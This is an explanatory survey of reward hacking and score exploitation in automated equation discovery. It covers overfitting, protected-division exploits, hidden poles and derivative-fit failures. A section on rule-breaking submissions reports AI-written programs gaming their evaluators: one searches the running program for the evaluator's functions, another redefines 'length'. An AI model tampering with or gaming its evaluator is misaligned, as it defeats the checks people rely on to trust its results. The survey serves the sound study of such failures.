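# Reward hacking and objective exploitation in automated equation discovery

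## Searching for an equation, and what it means to exploit the score

Symbolic regression, or equation discovery, is the search for a formula that explains a set of measurements and whose form isn't fixed in advance. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form, such as a straight line y = a + bx, and the computer finds a and b. In symbolic regression, the computer must also find the form, from among all the formulas it can build with additions, divisions, sines, logarithms and whatever other operations the user allows. Attempts to automate this go back at least to the 1970s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes two later landmarks: John Koza's 1992 work on genetic programming, which became one of the most successful general approaches, and Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's 2009 work, which recovered conservation relations from motion data.

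Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, write the problem as y = m(x, θ) + ε, where y is the measured value, m is a formula with inputs x and constants θ, and ε is random noise. The intended law is the formula m that produced the data. With real measurements, nobody knows m, and the intended law is the scientific relation the user hopes to find.

An equation discovery program searches for formulas that improve a score, which it computes from each candidate formula and the data. It relies on a score because the true law is not yet known, so it cannot check candidates against that law. Sometimes the score improves a great deal and the formula is still wrong.

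### The search loop and its parts

Most systems store an equation as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the leaves. *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (Hayes, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sin(cx)/log(y). Division is at the root, the left branch holds the sine with the product of c and x below it, and the right branch holds the logarithm of y. Reading each operator before the branches below it, and the whole left branch before the right, gives the sequence (÷, sin, ×, c, x, log, y), so a program that can generate sequences of symbols can generate equations.

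An expression's structure is its tree with the constants left blank. For example, sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π) share the structure sin(ax + b) (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*). The number of structures grows very fast with the length of the expression. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) used one variable and six operators and counted 80,407 different expressions of at most ten symbols and 1,083,803 of at most twelve. They counted equivalent expressions, such as x(x + p) and px + x², only once. At ten symbols, there are about fifty times as many trees as different expressions.

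The search consists of two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a structure for the equation, and the inner loop fits its constants, usually by adjusting an initial guess until the mean squared error, the average of (y − f(x))² over the data, stops falling. The outer loop uses the remaining error as the structure's score to decide which candidates to keep and what to propose next. Hayes and colleagues give a common version of the score, 1/(1 + NMSE), where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by the variance of y. A perfect fit scores 1, and a formula that always predicts the average scores 0.5. Genetic programming researchers call this score fitness, reinforcement learning researchers call it reward, and with the sign reversed it is a loss.

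Error alone is a poor measure of an equation, because a long enough formula can fit any set of points arbitrarily closely. Most systems therefore also penalize complexity, measured by the length of the equation or the number of its constants. Many keep a Pareto front, the set of equations for which no other is both simpler and more accurate, and pick one from it at the "elbow", where further simplification sharply reduces accuracy.

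Outer loops come in several designs, four of which use the score to guide the search. *Prompting Neural-Guided Equation Discovery Based on Residuals* (2025) also makes this point about three of the four.

Genetic programming keeps a population of equations. To build a new generation, it draws a few equations at random and takes the fittest as a parent. It then replaces a piece of that parent with a piece of another parent (crossover), sometimes swaps in a new random piece (mutation), and repeats until the generation is complete.

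In reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy generates equations symbol by symbol. Each finished equation receives a reward, and training (by policy gradients, for instance) makes high-reward sequences more likely.

Bayesian sampling is a random walk among equations. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) used a "Bayesian machine scientist" that draws equations in proportion to their plausibility given the data. It computes this plausibility from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability an equation's structure assigns to the data, averaged over all values of its constants.

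Language models propose equations as text or code and revise them based on the resulting scores. In the benchmark from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model has up to thirty turns in which it can run its own Python analysis before submitting a formula as Python code.

### Reward hacking, defined for equations

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy, which the machine optimises. The pair is hackable if one behaviour scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just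 the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans just the other two rooms scores 0, although the second robot's work is worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen.

In equation discovery, the equations correspond to behaviours, the score to the proxy, and agreement with the intended law to the true reward. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report a clear case in *Unsatz*, where language models request experiments on simulated systems and write equations for them. In one simulated ecology, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted a set of equations and later a revision, both based on the same eight experimental runs. The revision cut the error on those runs by 76% but raised the error on hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. It had replaced −0.054b³, a term that kept a population b in check, with a quadratic.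 At the lowest feed rate, the new equation makes b grow without bound once it passes 0.97, a level that the runs at that feed rate never reached. One hidden test started with b near 7.3, at a feed rate where the threshold was 1.8.

The definition becomes very simple if the user wants exact recovery, an equation algebraically equivalent to the law. The true reward is then 1 for the law and 0 for everything else, and the score is hackable exactly when some wrong equation scores higher than the law. (Where there is a charge for length, this means the law in its best-scoring form.)

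The condition is harder to satisfy when the search trains a policy, because the score must then rank probability distributions over equations. Suppose the law scores 1, a near miss scores 0.99 and a bad formula scores 0. A policy that writes the law half the time and the bad formula the other half averages 0.5, while one that always writes the near miss averages 0.99 and never finds the law. The score is therefore hackable even though the law has the highest score. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

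This definition counts every reversal, even among equations that no search would ever visit, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict. A hackable score may also do no harm, since the search may never reach a misranked equation. But the trouble can start even if the search isn't good enough to find the best-scoring equation, as long as it tends to move towards higher scores, as in the ecology case.

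### Three kinds of exploitation

When a score measures only how well an equation fits the data, a wrong equation can score as well as the true law or better, even if the score is computed correctly and the equation obeys the rules of the task. For example, on a nuclear-physics problem in the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

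A score can also be defective, meaning that it differs from the quantity its designer meant to compute. Suppose an evaluator drops every data point at which a formula is undefined and averages the error over the rest. A formula can then improve its score by being undefined wherever it would fit badly. A more ordinary defect arises when the inner loop stops before it has found the best constants, which gives the structure a worse score than it deserves. Wang and colleagues point out that poor fitting can never give an equation a better score than it deserves, but it can rank the true law below a wrong equation.

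Finally, a submission can break the rules of the task. Huang and colleagues rejected formulas that hid their flexibility outside the declared law, such as in lookup tables or an excessive number of fitted constants. The share of tasks that failed this check ranged from 0 to 9.3% across fourteen language models. The judge was a language model that could run code, and on the validity rubric as a whole it agreed with domain experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Searches over general programs have produced more extreme cases. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people working with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves code with the help of language models. One user described a program that had defined its own type of list with a new meaning for "length". *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a supposed scheduling algorithm, written by Gemini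 3.5 Flash, that searched the running program for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to pick its best answer. Neither task was equation discovery, but a language model that submits its equation as code may have similar opportunities.

The boundaries are not sharp. A formula with forty constants is a violation if the task limits the number of constants, and otherwise an ordinary overfit. Earlier work draws a related distinction between tampering with the process that produces the reward and gaming the reward without touching that process. Skalse and colleagues find that distinction somewhat imprecise too.

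### Scoring the intended law

A search can also return a wrong equation because it never reached the intended law, even though the law would have scored better. To distinguish this from exploitation, one can fit the intended law's constants to the same data and score it exactly as the search scores its candidates, including penalties. If the law scores better than the returned equation, the search failed, and more computing time or a better outer loop might help. If it scores worse, the problem is the score, because even a perfect search would have returned a wrong equation, and a stronger search will only find one sooner. If they tie, the score does not distinguish between them.

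Poor fitting can make a search discard a better equation than the one it keeps. Wang and colleagues used a better method to refit the candidates that a language-model search had discarded on 129 problems. On average, 22.16% of the discarded candidates would have beaten the equation that the search held at the time, and in the worst run 65.75% would have. They also tested a common routine, a single start of the optimiser BFGS, on 200 candidates that had improved a search. In 70% of cases, its fit was substantially worse than the best that any of four fitters achieved. Both equations are therefore worth scoring twice, once with the search's own fitter and once with a more thorough one. If the law scores worse than the other equation with the search's fitter but better with the more thorough one, the defect lies in how the search computes its score.

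Kronberger and colleagues isolated failures of search. For two real datasets, on friction in rough pipes and on acceleration in galaxies, they fitted every distinct expression up to a length limit, so they knew which scored best. Genetic programming was less likely to find those expressions than an idealised random search that tries each distinct expression once, and it kept evaluating equivalents of expressions it had already tried. The random search had an advantage, since its list had no duplicates. Even so, the score cannot explain why genetic programming missed the target expressions, because they were the ones that scored best. Fitting every expression also makes it possible to test a search without a known law, at least for short formulas.

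The simplest example of the score failing is a constant function. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from y = 31 plus noise, with 10 to 1,000 points and four noise levels, and ran PySR, a popular genetic programming package, with its default settings. It returned a needlessly complex formula every time. Any longer formula that includes the constant as a special case has a squared error at least as low, so the constant can at best tie on error. Choosing the formula at the elbow of the Pareto front does not help, because the simplest formula sits at the very end of the front, where there is no elbow. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo advocate the Bayesian method that did well in the same comparison, and other PySR settings might behave differently, but the argument about the elbow does not depend on either.

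Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues turned the calculation into a systematic experiment. Their score is the description length, the amount of information needed to state an equation and then describe the data using it, so lower is better. They subtracted the true law's description length from that of each equation their sampler visited, so a negative difference means that a wrong equation beat the law. With 100 data points and little noise, no equation scored lower than the law. Some datasets gave negative differences from a noise level of about 0.6, and nearly all did above 2. Those datasets no longer contained enough information to single out the law from the data alone.

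*Unsatz* reports a similar check. In 490 failed investigations, Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the experiments the language model had chosen, and in 268 of them it passed the hidden tests, so the data were often good enough. The check doesn't show whether the true structure would also have had the lower error on the data the model saw, which is what distinguishes a failure of search from a failure of the score. Another of their counts bears more directly on this. In 48 investigations, a model's final equations predicted worse than an earlier submission fitted to the same data, and in 35 of those the final equations had the lower training error, so the score ranked the two in the wrong order.

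The calculation requires a known law, so it is mostly limited to synthetic problems. The search must also be able to reach that law. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) warns that the best solution may not be expressible with the building blocks supplied, in which case the choice of building blocks is at fault.

### "Overfitting" and "reward hacking"

Most of the literature on symbolic regression describes overfitting or spurious equations and does not use the term "reward hacking". Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use "structural overfitting" for the drift towards increasingly complex formulas, and *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) refers to the "ambiguity of error-based reward signals". Safety researchers use "reward hacking", and the term has spread to people who search over programs with language models. It does not imply intent, since the definition by Skalse and colleagues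 compares two orderings and can be satisfied by a genetic algorithm with no model of anything.

There is a good case for using a single term, because overfitting fits the definition. The proxy is the score on a finite sample, the goal is accuracy on all other data, and past some point the score improves while accuracy gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. The result does not depend on whether the difference comes from noise or from a bug, so theory can treat both together.

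There is a practical case against using either "overfitting" or "reward hacking" for every such failure. An equation that has fitted noise predicts fresh data poorly, and more data makes the problem smaller. A program that has tampered with the evaluator can score just as well on fresh data, because the same evaluator does the scoring. An equation can also predict new points well inside the range of the data and fail outside it, which is not overfitting in the usual sense. The term "overfitting" will lead people to use a larger sample or a heavier complexity penalty, neither of which fixes a faulty evaluator, while "reward hacking" may lead them to look for a cheat where there is only noise. "Exploitation of the score" covers all of these cases, provided the writer specifies the kind.

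## Why a wrong equation can fit the data as well as the right one

A wrong equation can score well without exploiting a flaw in the scoring if it closely matches the true law over the range the data cover, or if it happens to fit the noise in a particular sample.

### What an error score compares

Researchers often report the mean squared error as its square root, the RMSE, or as R². The RMSE has the same units as y. R² equals 1 − NMSE, where the NMSE is the mean squared error divided by the variance of y. R² is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a formula that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. An R² near 1 can make a fit look better than it is. Basiri and Nicholson (2026) note in *AutoSINDy* that an R² of 0.99 still means a root-mean-square error of a tenth of the standard deviation of y.

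Some programs instead maximise the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, also called R². Shifting or rescaling the predictions does not change this score. Haut, Banzhaf and Punch (2022), in *Correlation versus RMSE Loss Functions in Symbolic Regression Tasks*, show a model with a squared correlation of 0.9999 and an RMSE of 22.24. A final straight-line fit, which shifted and rescaled the predictions, cut the RMSE to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. They use this property deliberately so that the search can look for the right shape first and leave the scale until last. On several benchmarks, this approach found more accurate formulas than a search on RMSE. The search can still return the wrong shape, however. For the target 6.87 + 29.58√(x₀x₃x₄), with 200 points and 14% noise, it returned 1406.43 + 0.133x₀x₃x₄, which has the right variables but no square root.

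All these measures use only a formula's values at the sampled points. If every measurement is at a whole-number value of x, adding 5 sin(πx) to a formula leaves its error unchanged, because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. Between those points, the added term changes the formula's values by up to 5. Repeating the measurements at the same values of x would not reveal this difference. A penalty for length would reject the formula with the added term, but not a wrong formula that is shorter than the true law.

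### A polynomial that imitates two sines

Near ties are more common than exact ones. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* includes a test with the target

f(x) = x³ + x² + x + sin(x²) + sin(x)

and twenty points between −1 and 1. To see how close a wrong formula can come, replace each sine by the start of its power series: sin(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … and sin(x²) = x² − x⁶/6 + …. Collecting terms gives a polynomial without any sines:

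p(x) = 2x + 2x² + (5/6)x³ + x⁵/120 − x⁶/6.

The largest omitted term is x¹⁰/120, which is at most 0.0083 inside the interval. At x = 1, the target is about 4.683 and the polynomial 4.675. Across the interval, the mean squared difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and R² is above 0.99999. Outside the interval, the two diverge quickly. At x = 2, the target is about 14.2 and the polynomial 8.3. At x = 3, they are about 39.6 and −73.0, because the term −x⁶/6 has grown to −121.5 and the polynomial lacks the later terms that would offset it.

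With exact data, a perfect search would still choose the target, because the target has zero error and the polynomial doesn't. But if the data has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, less than 1% of the spread in y, the polynomial has the lower error in roughly a third of all datasets of twenty points, even before anyone adjusts its coefficients to the data. Adding points in the same interval reduces this fraction slowly. With noise of 0.1, it would take about 50,000 points to bring the fraction down to 2%, whereas a single measurement at x = 3 would be enough to distinguish the two equations.

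Real programs fail on this target in a similar way. DSR, which uses reinforcement learning, DSO, which combines it with genetic programming, and the genetic programming systems GOMEA and PySR all returned formulas with very low error on the interval and the wrong structure. Only EGRL-SR, the program that the paper introduces, returned the target exactly. The data had no noise, so by the test of scoring the intended law these were failures of search, not of the score. But the score did little to guide the search. On the common scale 1/(1 + NMSE), the target scores 1 and the polynomial about 0.999999, and a program that has reached such a formula has almost nothing left to gain by changing its structure. (The paper's remedy was a reward given only for matching every point.)

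One target chosen by the developers of the winning program isn't enough to rank the methods. Their wider comparison gave each program twelve attempts per target. For targets of 13 or 14 symbols, exact recovery was 100% for EGRL-SR, 61% for DSR, 47% for PySR, 29% for DSO and 26% for GOMEA. When the developers added noise to y, recovery by PySR and GOMEA fell almost to zero, which they attribute to overfitting. Part of that fall may be due to the strict criterion, which required the constants to match too.

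### Luck in a large pool

A formula that resembles the law much less closely can also win, if the search tries enough of them. Take 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, and a wrong formula whose predictions differ from the law's by 0.5σ (root mean square). Write dᵢ for the difference at each point and εᵢ for the noise. The wrong formula's total squared error then exceeds the law's by

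Σdᵢ² − 2Σdᵢεᵢ.

The first sum is 25σ². The other part averages zero with a standard deviation of 10σ², so the wrong formula has a lower error than the law only when the noise shifts the comparison in its favour by more than 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6%. Among a thousand such formulas, however, an average of about six will have a lower error than the law, and a search that keeps the formula with the lowest error will keep one of them.

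Fitting the constants lowers the training error further. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* with a standard result. On average, the error on fresh measurements at the same inputs equals the training error plus (2/n)Σcov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), where n is the number of data points, yᵢ is a measured value and ŷᵢ is its fitted prediction. The covariance is large when the predictions move with the noise in y. For a linear formula with p fitted constants, the correction is 2pσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, so five constants and 100 points make the training error too low by a tenth of that variance. That figure assumes a fixed structure. In a search over structures, different noise can lead to a different formula, so the predictions follow the noise more closely than the number of constants in the final formula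 would suggest.

Soltani and colleagues also showed how easy it is to produce formulas that fit noisy data better than the true one. They took seven known formulas and generated 100 training points from each, with noise of 10% of the standard deviation of y. They then replaced a random part of the true formula with a random subtree and fitted the constants from 100 starting points. For each of the seven, they repeated this until they had 100 altered formulas with lower training error than the original. Choosing by training error from a pool of the true formula and its 100 altered versions gave the worst or nearly the worst results on 10,000 noise-free test points for almost every target. It also favoured the longest formulas. The experiment shows that many better-fitting formulas exist close to the true one, but not how often an ordinary search finds them, because Soltani and colleagues built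 the pools to overfit.

*Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary searches. It reports that genetic programming overfit almost all the datasets tested, which came from equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. For the paper's own sampler, choosing the formula with the lowest error on separate validation data worked better than choosing the one with the best training score, though selecting on validation data has its own bias. Choosing the most frequent formula in the final population worked better than either.

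The usual definition of overfitting covers all these cases. *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) defines a formula as overfitting if some other formula has a higher error on the training sample but a lower error over the whole distribution the sample came from. The polynomial p(x) may overfit by this definition when noise gives it a lower training error than the right equation, but its extra error on new points between −1 and 1 is tiny, and its serious errors lie outside that range.

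### A bound on the cost of searching

Learning theory can put a limit on the part that luck plays. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula f that the search may use satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C₁RG√(s/n) + C₂B√(log T/n) + C₃√(log(1/δ)/n).

Here L̂(f) is the average loss on the n training points and L(f) is the expected loss on new data. The term with RG accounts for fitting the constants. It depends on the maximum number of nodes s in the tree, the maximum norm R of the vector of constants, and the sensitivity G, the most any prediction can change per unit change in that vector. The term with log T accounts for choosing a structure, where T is the number of allowed structures and B is the largest magnitude of any prediction. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. Since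 the inequality holds for every allowed formula at once, it also holds for whichever one the search returns.

The logarithm comes from picking the luckiest of many structures, as with the pool of a thousand formulas. The proof measures how well each structure can match random signs at the data points, which varies by around B/√n from sample to sample. The best of T structures can gain at most about B√(2 log T/n) from this variation. In the count of distinct expressions by Kronberger and colleagues, going from ten symbols to twelve raises the number more than thirteenfold, to about a million, but raises √(log T) by only 11%, which is why a search among a million formulas can still generalise.

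Nomura and colleagues assume that the data points are independent draws from one distribution and that new data come from the same distribution. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction does, so squared error qualifies only after rescaling or on a bounded range. Predictions must also stay within B, and constants within R. Division by something near zero can push predictions past B, and an expression such as exp(exp(cx)) can make G enormous.

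With 100 points, B = 1 and the million expressions above, √(log T/n) is 0.37. The usual textbook constant of 2√2 raises the structure term to about 1.05, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing at that size. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case approach may be conservative, and it is more useful for explaining why limits on size, depth and unstable operators help. A low expected loss also does not identify the law. The polynomial p(x) has a very low expected loss on new points between −1 and 1, but the bound does not apply at x = 3.

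Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026) argue in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* that generalisation depends on the depth of the expression tree and the stability of its operators, not on the number of possible trees. Their risk bound scales as Lᵈ/√n, where d is the depth and L is the largest factor by which an operator can magnify a change in its inputs. This shorthand omits the number of operators, K, and the number of inputs each one takes, b. The full multiplier is (Kb√2·L)ᵈ⁻¹. For eight two-input operators, L = 1 and depth 5, it is 262,144. Counting all binary trees of that depth by the method of Nomura and colleagues gives a √(log T) of only about 11, where T is the number of trees. Kocabay and colleagues also write that their estimates mainly concern fitting within a fixed structure, and their experiments used trees of fixed depth. Their result supports keeping operators stable,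 but it gives no reason to ignore the effect of choosing among structures.

### Laws of motion

Many laws describe how a system changes, in the form ẋ = f(x), where x is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity) and ẋ is its rate of change. Instruments usually record x, not ẋ, at a series of times. Successive recorded points depend on each other, which violates the independence assumption in both bounds.

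SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a widely used method that Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, x², x³ and sin(x). The program estimates ẋ from the recorded states and fits it by least squares as a weighted sum of the library terms. It then deletes every term whose coefficient is below a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until the list stops changing. This is much faster than a search over trees. However, the score measures error in ẋ, while the user often wants to predict x.

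Estimating the derivative ẋ amplifies the noise. The slope between two measurements a time h apart, each with noise σ, has noise √2σ/h, so the noise grows as the measurements get closer together. In simulations by Basiri and Nicholson, which smoothed the data first, noise equal to 1% of the spread of the states caused an error of 45% in the estimated derivatives of a simple oscillator, and 5% noise caused an error of 224%.

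An equation that scores well on derivatives can still predict poorly. To simulate a system, a program computes ẋ at the starting state, takes a small step, and repeats the calculation from the new state. Small errors in the equation therefore change the states at which the program evaluates it next, whereas the derivative score always uses recorded states. If the fitted equation is wrong by at most δ, and the true f changes by at most Λ per unit change in x, the simulated state can be wrong by as much as δ(e^(Λt) − 1)/Λ after time t. With Λ = 1 and t = 10, that is about 22,000 times δ. This is a worst case, since many systems damp errors instead of magnifying them. But once a simulation leaves the region that the data covered, the fit no longer limits δ.

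Basiri and Nicholson measured the difference in 960 trials per method, using six simulated systems, eight noise levels from 0 to 20%, and twenty random seeds. They tested each equation on a noise-free trajectory from a new starting point, comparing first its derivatives and then a two-second simulation. Their own method, AutoSINDy, uses PySR to build the library.

| Method | Derivative R² ≥ 0.99 | Simulation R² ≥ 0.99 | Simulation R² < 0 |
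|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 65.8% | 4.0% |
| SINDy with a large fixed library | 45.0% | 15.2% | 49.9% |
| Weak-form SINDy, same library | 25.9% | 0.7% | 65.0% |
| PySR alone | 22.3% | 6.6% | 54.4% |

Of standard SINDy's 479 simulations with R² below zero, 381 ran to the end but produced a wrong trajectory. One of the six systems is chaotic, however, so rounding errors would eventually make even the true equation's simulation drift away from a reference trajectory. For that system, a poor long simulation is weaker evidence against an equation.

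Noisy derivatives are only part of the explanation. The weak form of SINDy avoids them by multiplying the equation by smooth test functions and integrating over short time windows. Yet with the large library its simulations were the worst of all, and it failed on three of the six systems even without noise. The choice of test function also matters. *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026) compares three variants, with 200 fitted models each, at noise levels up to 30%. Standard SINDy and a weak form with bump-shaped test functions each produced 12 unstable models, while the version with Fourier test functions produced none.

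A model can predict derivatives almost perfectly and still produce a useless simulation, as a damped pendulum shows. The true law for its angular velocity x₁ is ẋ₁ = −0.25x₁ − 5 sin(x₀), where x₀ is the angle, and the training data included swings from −1.88 to 2.70 radians. SINDy, given noise-free data and a library of polynomials, found a cubic model with an R² on a new trajectory of 0.9990 for the derivatives and 0.9831 for the simulation. When Basiri and Nicholson started the model at rest at π − 0.1, a larger swing than any in the training data, the simulation diverged. A real pendulum released there falls back, because sin(x₀) stays positive until π. The cubic approximation x₀ − x₀³/6 turns negative at about 2.45. A fitted cubic turns negative somewhat later, and beyond that point it pushes the pendulum outwards with increasing force. With sines in the library, a variant of AutoSINDy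 recovered the true terms and simulated both swings with an R² of 1.0000.

Even a new trajectory may not expose a wrong term. In another test system, the damping term is x₁cos(x₀), and for small swings cos(x₀) is close to 1. AutoSINDy returned plain x₁ in 118 of 160 runs, and 117 of those models still had a derivative R² above 0.99 on the new trajectory. Basiri and Nicholson conclude that telling the two terms apart would require data with larger swings. They found the same on the Duffing oscillator, a system with two resting positions, where their default recording covered only positions from 0.69 to 1.32. With noise-free data and a lower threshold than usual, standard SINDy had an R² of 0.987 in training and −1.165 on the new trajectory. When they cut the recording so that it missed the first large swing, none of the five methods they compared reached a median R² above 0.84, although thousands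 of points remained.

One response is to score the simulated trajectory directly. *SD-DPC* (2026) fits SINDy's coefficients to predictions several steps ahead. With a single step of forward Euler, the simplest integration method, this reduces to ordinary SINDy with slopes between neighbouring points. Additional steps penalise accumulated errors. This brings the score closer to what the user wants, but makes it depend on the integration method. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) analyses a simplified case near a resting state and finds that training on long simulations favours models that are stable under the chosen integrator and step size, regardless of the true dynamics. A stable simulation can therefore be a numerical effect. Even a perfect fit can give the wrong constant. If the law is ẋ = −x and the program simulates it using forward Euler with a step of 0.5, the equation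 that reproduces the recorded states exactly is ẋ = −0.787x.

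## Scores produced by fitted constants and faulty arithmetic

An error in fitting a formula's constants, or in evaluating the formula at the data points, can determine which formula scores best. Division by zero is the oldest example.

### Protected operators

A program that assembles formulas without checking them will soon divide by zero or take the logarithm of a negative number, and a single undefined value invalidates every later step of the calculation. Genetic programming usually avoids this with "protected" operators, which return an ordinary number when the true result is undefined. In Koza's early work, any division by zero returned 1. In 2026, Soltani and colleagues still used a protected division, which returns the numerator whenever the denominator is within 10⁻⁶ of zero.

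The number returned for division by zero is arbitrary, and a search can exploit it. Under Koza's rule, which returns 1, the expression 0/(x − 3) equals 1 at x = 3 and 0 everywhere else. If a formula's prediction is too low by r at a data point with x = 3, adding r × (0/(x − 3)) removes that error without changing predictions at other values of x. In ordinary algebra the added term is zero wherever it is defined, so the printed formula does not describe the function that was scored. Dick (2017), in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, writes that genetic programming often exploits such details, improving the fit to the training data but harming predictions elsewhere.

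Protection can also keep a bad formula in the search. With ordinary arithmetic, a data point at x = 3 would give 1/(x − 3) an infinite error, and the search would discard it. With protected division, the formula predicts 1 at that point and remains a candidate, although it predicts 1,000 at x = 3.001. Deleting every formula that is undefined somewhere in the training data is not enough either. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) points out that both approaches ensure good behaviour only at the training points.

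### A pole between two data points

A formula can go badly wrong without ever triggering the protection. Suppose the measurements are at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a formula's prediction at x = 0.5 is too low by r. Add the term

a/(x − 0.5001), with a = −0.0001r.

At x = 0.5 the denominator is −0.0001, so the term equals r and the error disappears. At x = 0.6 the term changes the prediction by only about 0.001r, and by less at points farther away. The term has a pole at x = 0.5001, meaning it becomes infinite there. A protected division with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ never takes effect, because the denominator is at least 10⁻⁴ in size at every data point.

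New data would probably miss the pole too. The term is larger than r only within 0.0001 of the pole, so about two of 10,000 test points chosen at random between 0 and 1 would fall in that range. But the average squared error over the whole interval is infinite, and the generalisation bound of Nomura and colleagues does not apply. Each such repair adds two constants. A complexity penalty would count them against the equation, but the number of constants does not measure how much data a program can pack into the digits of a single one.

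Poles like this one occur in practice. Nakatsukasa and Trefethen (2025), in *Applications of AAA rational approximation*, review an algorithm that fits ratios of polynomials to sampled values. They report that it is least reliable for real functions on real intervals, where poles can appear between the sample points. Some of these poles are so close to a zero of the fitted function that the two nearly cancel farther away. In the example above, 1 + a/(x − 0.5001) likewise has a zero at x = 0.5001 + 0.0001r, right beside its pole. The algorithm does not search for laws, but it too fits only the sample points. Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010), in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic*, consider hidden poles a particularly damaging kind of overfitting, because errors near a pole can be extremely large.

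One response is to replace division with the analytic quotient, a/√(1 + b²), whose denominator is never below 1. Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues adopted it in *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) because of earlier evidence that it helps formulas generalise and protected division does not, though they warn that it is relatively hard to interpret. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses it. However, in *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022), which looked for formulas for the forces between atoms, the analytic quotient generally fit the training data better than ordinary division but did not predict the test data any better.

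Replacing division with the analytic quotient also makes some laws harder to write. When b is 1, the analytic quotient returns 0.71a instead of a, and when b is negative, the result has the wrong sign. Some laws, such as those in idealised models of resonance, have poles. In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) criticise neural-network methods that restrict denominators to prevent poles, because those methods cannot recover such laws.

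### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic can find a pole without a data point anywhere near it. Maarten Keijzer introduced it to genetic programming in 2003. The user states the range of each input. The program then works up the expression tree from the leaves, and at each operator it computes a range that is certain to contain every possible result:

- The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d].
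- The difference is [a − d, b − c].
- The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- The quotient runs from the smallest to the largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d, but is undefined if [c, d] contains zero.
- The logarithm of [a, b] is [log a, log b], but is undefined if a is zero or negative.

When x and y are both between 0 and 1, the denominator of x/(y + 0.5) lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the whole expression in [0, 2], so the formula is safe. In the hidden-pole example, the denominator x − 0.5001 lies in [−0.5001, 0.4999], which contains zero, so the program rejects the formula.

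If the stated ranges are right, the check never passes a formula with a pole, but it does reject some sound ones. It treats each appearance of a variable as if it could vary independently, so for x between 0 and 1 it puts x − x in [−1, 1] although the answer is always 0. Pennachin and colleagues give the example of 1/(1 + x·x) with x between −2 and 2. The denominator is never below 1, but the product rule puts x·x in [−4, 4] and the denominator therefore in [−3, 5]. (A separate squaring operator, with a rule of its own, would avoid this.)

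Their alternative, affine arithmetic, writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns (ε) that lie between −1 and 1. If x is 0.5 + 0.5ε, the ε terms in x − x cancel and the result is exactly 0. Products still need an approximation, and under Pennachin and colleagues' simple rule, x·x in the earlier example still gets the range from −4 to 4. On 15 test problems, their system made no extreme errors on unseen data. It also rescaled each formula's output to fit the data, and they found that neither the rescaling nor the range check was reliable alone.

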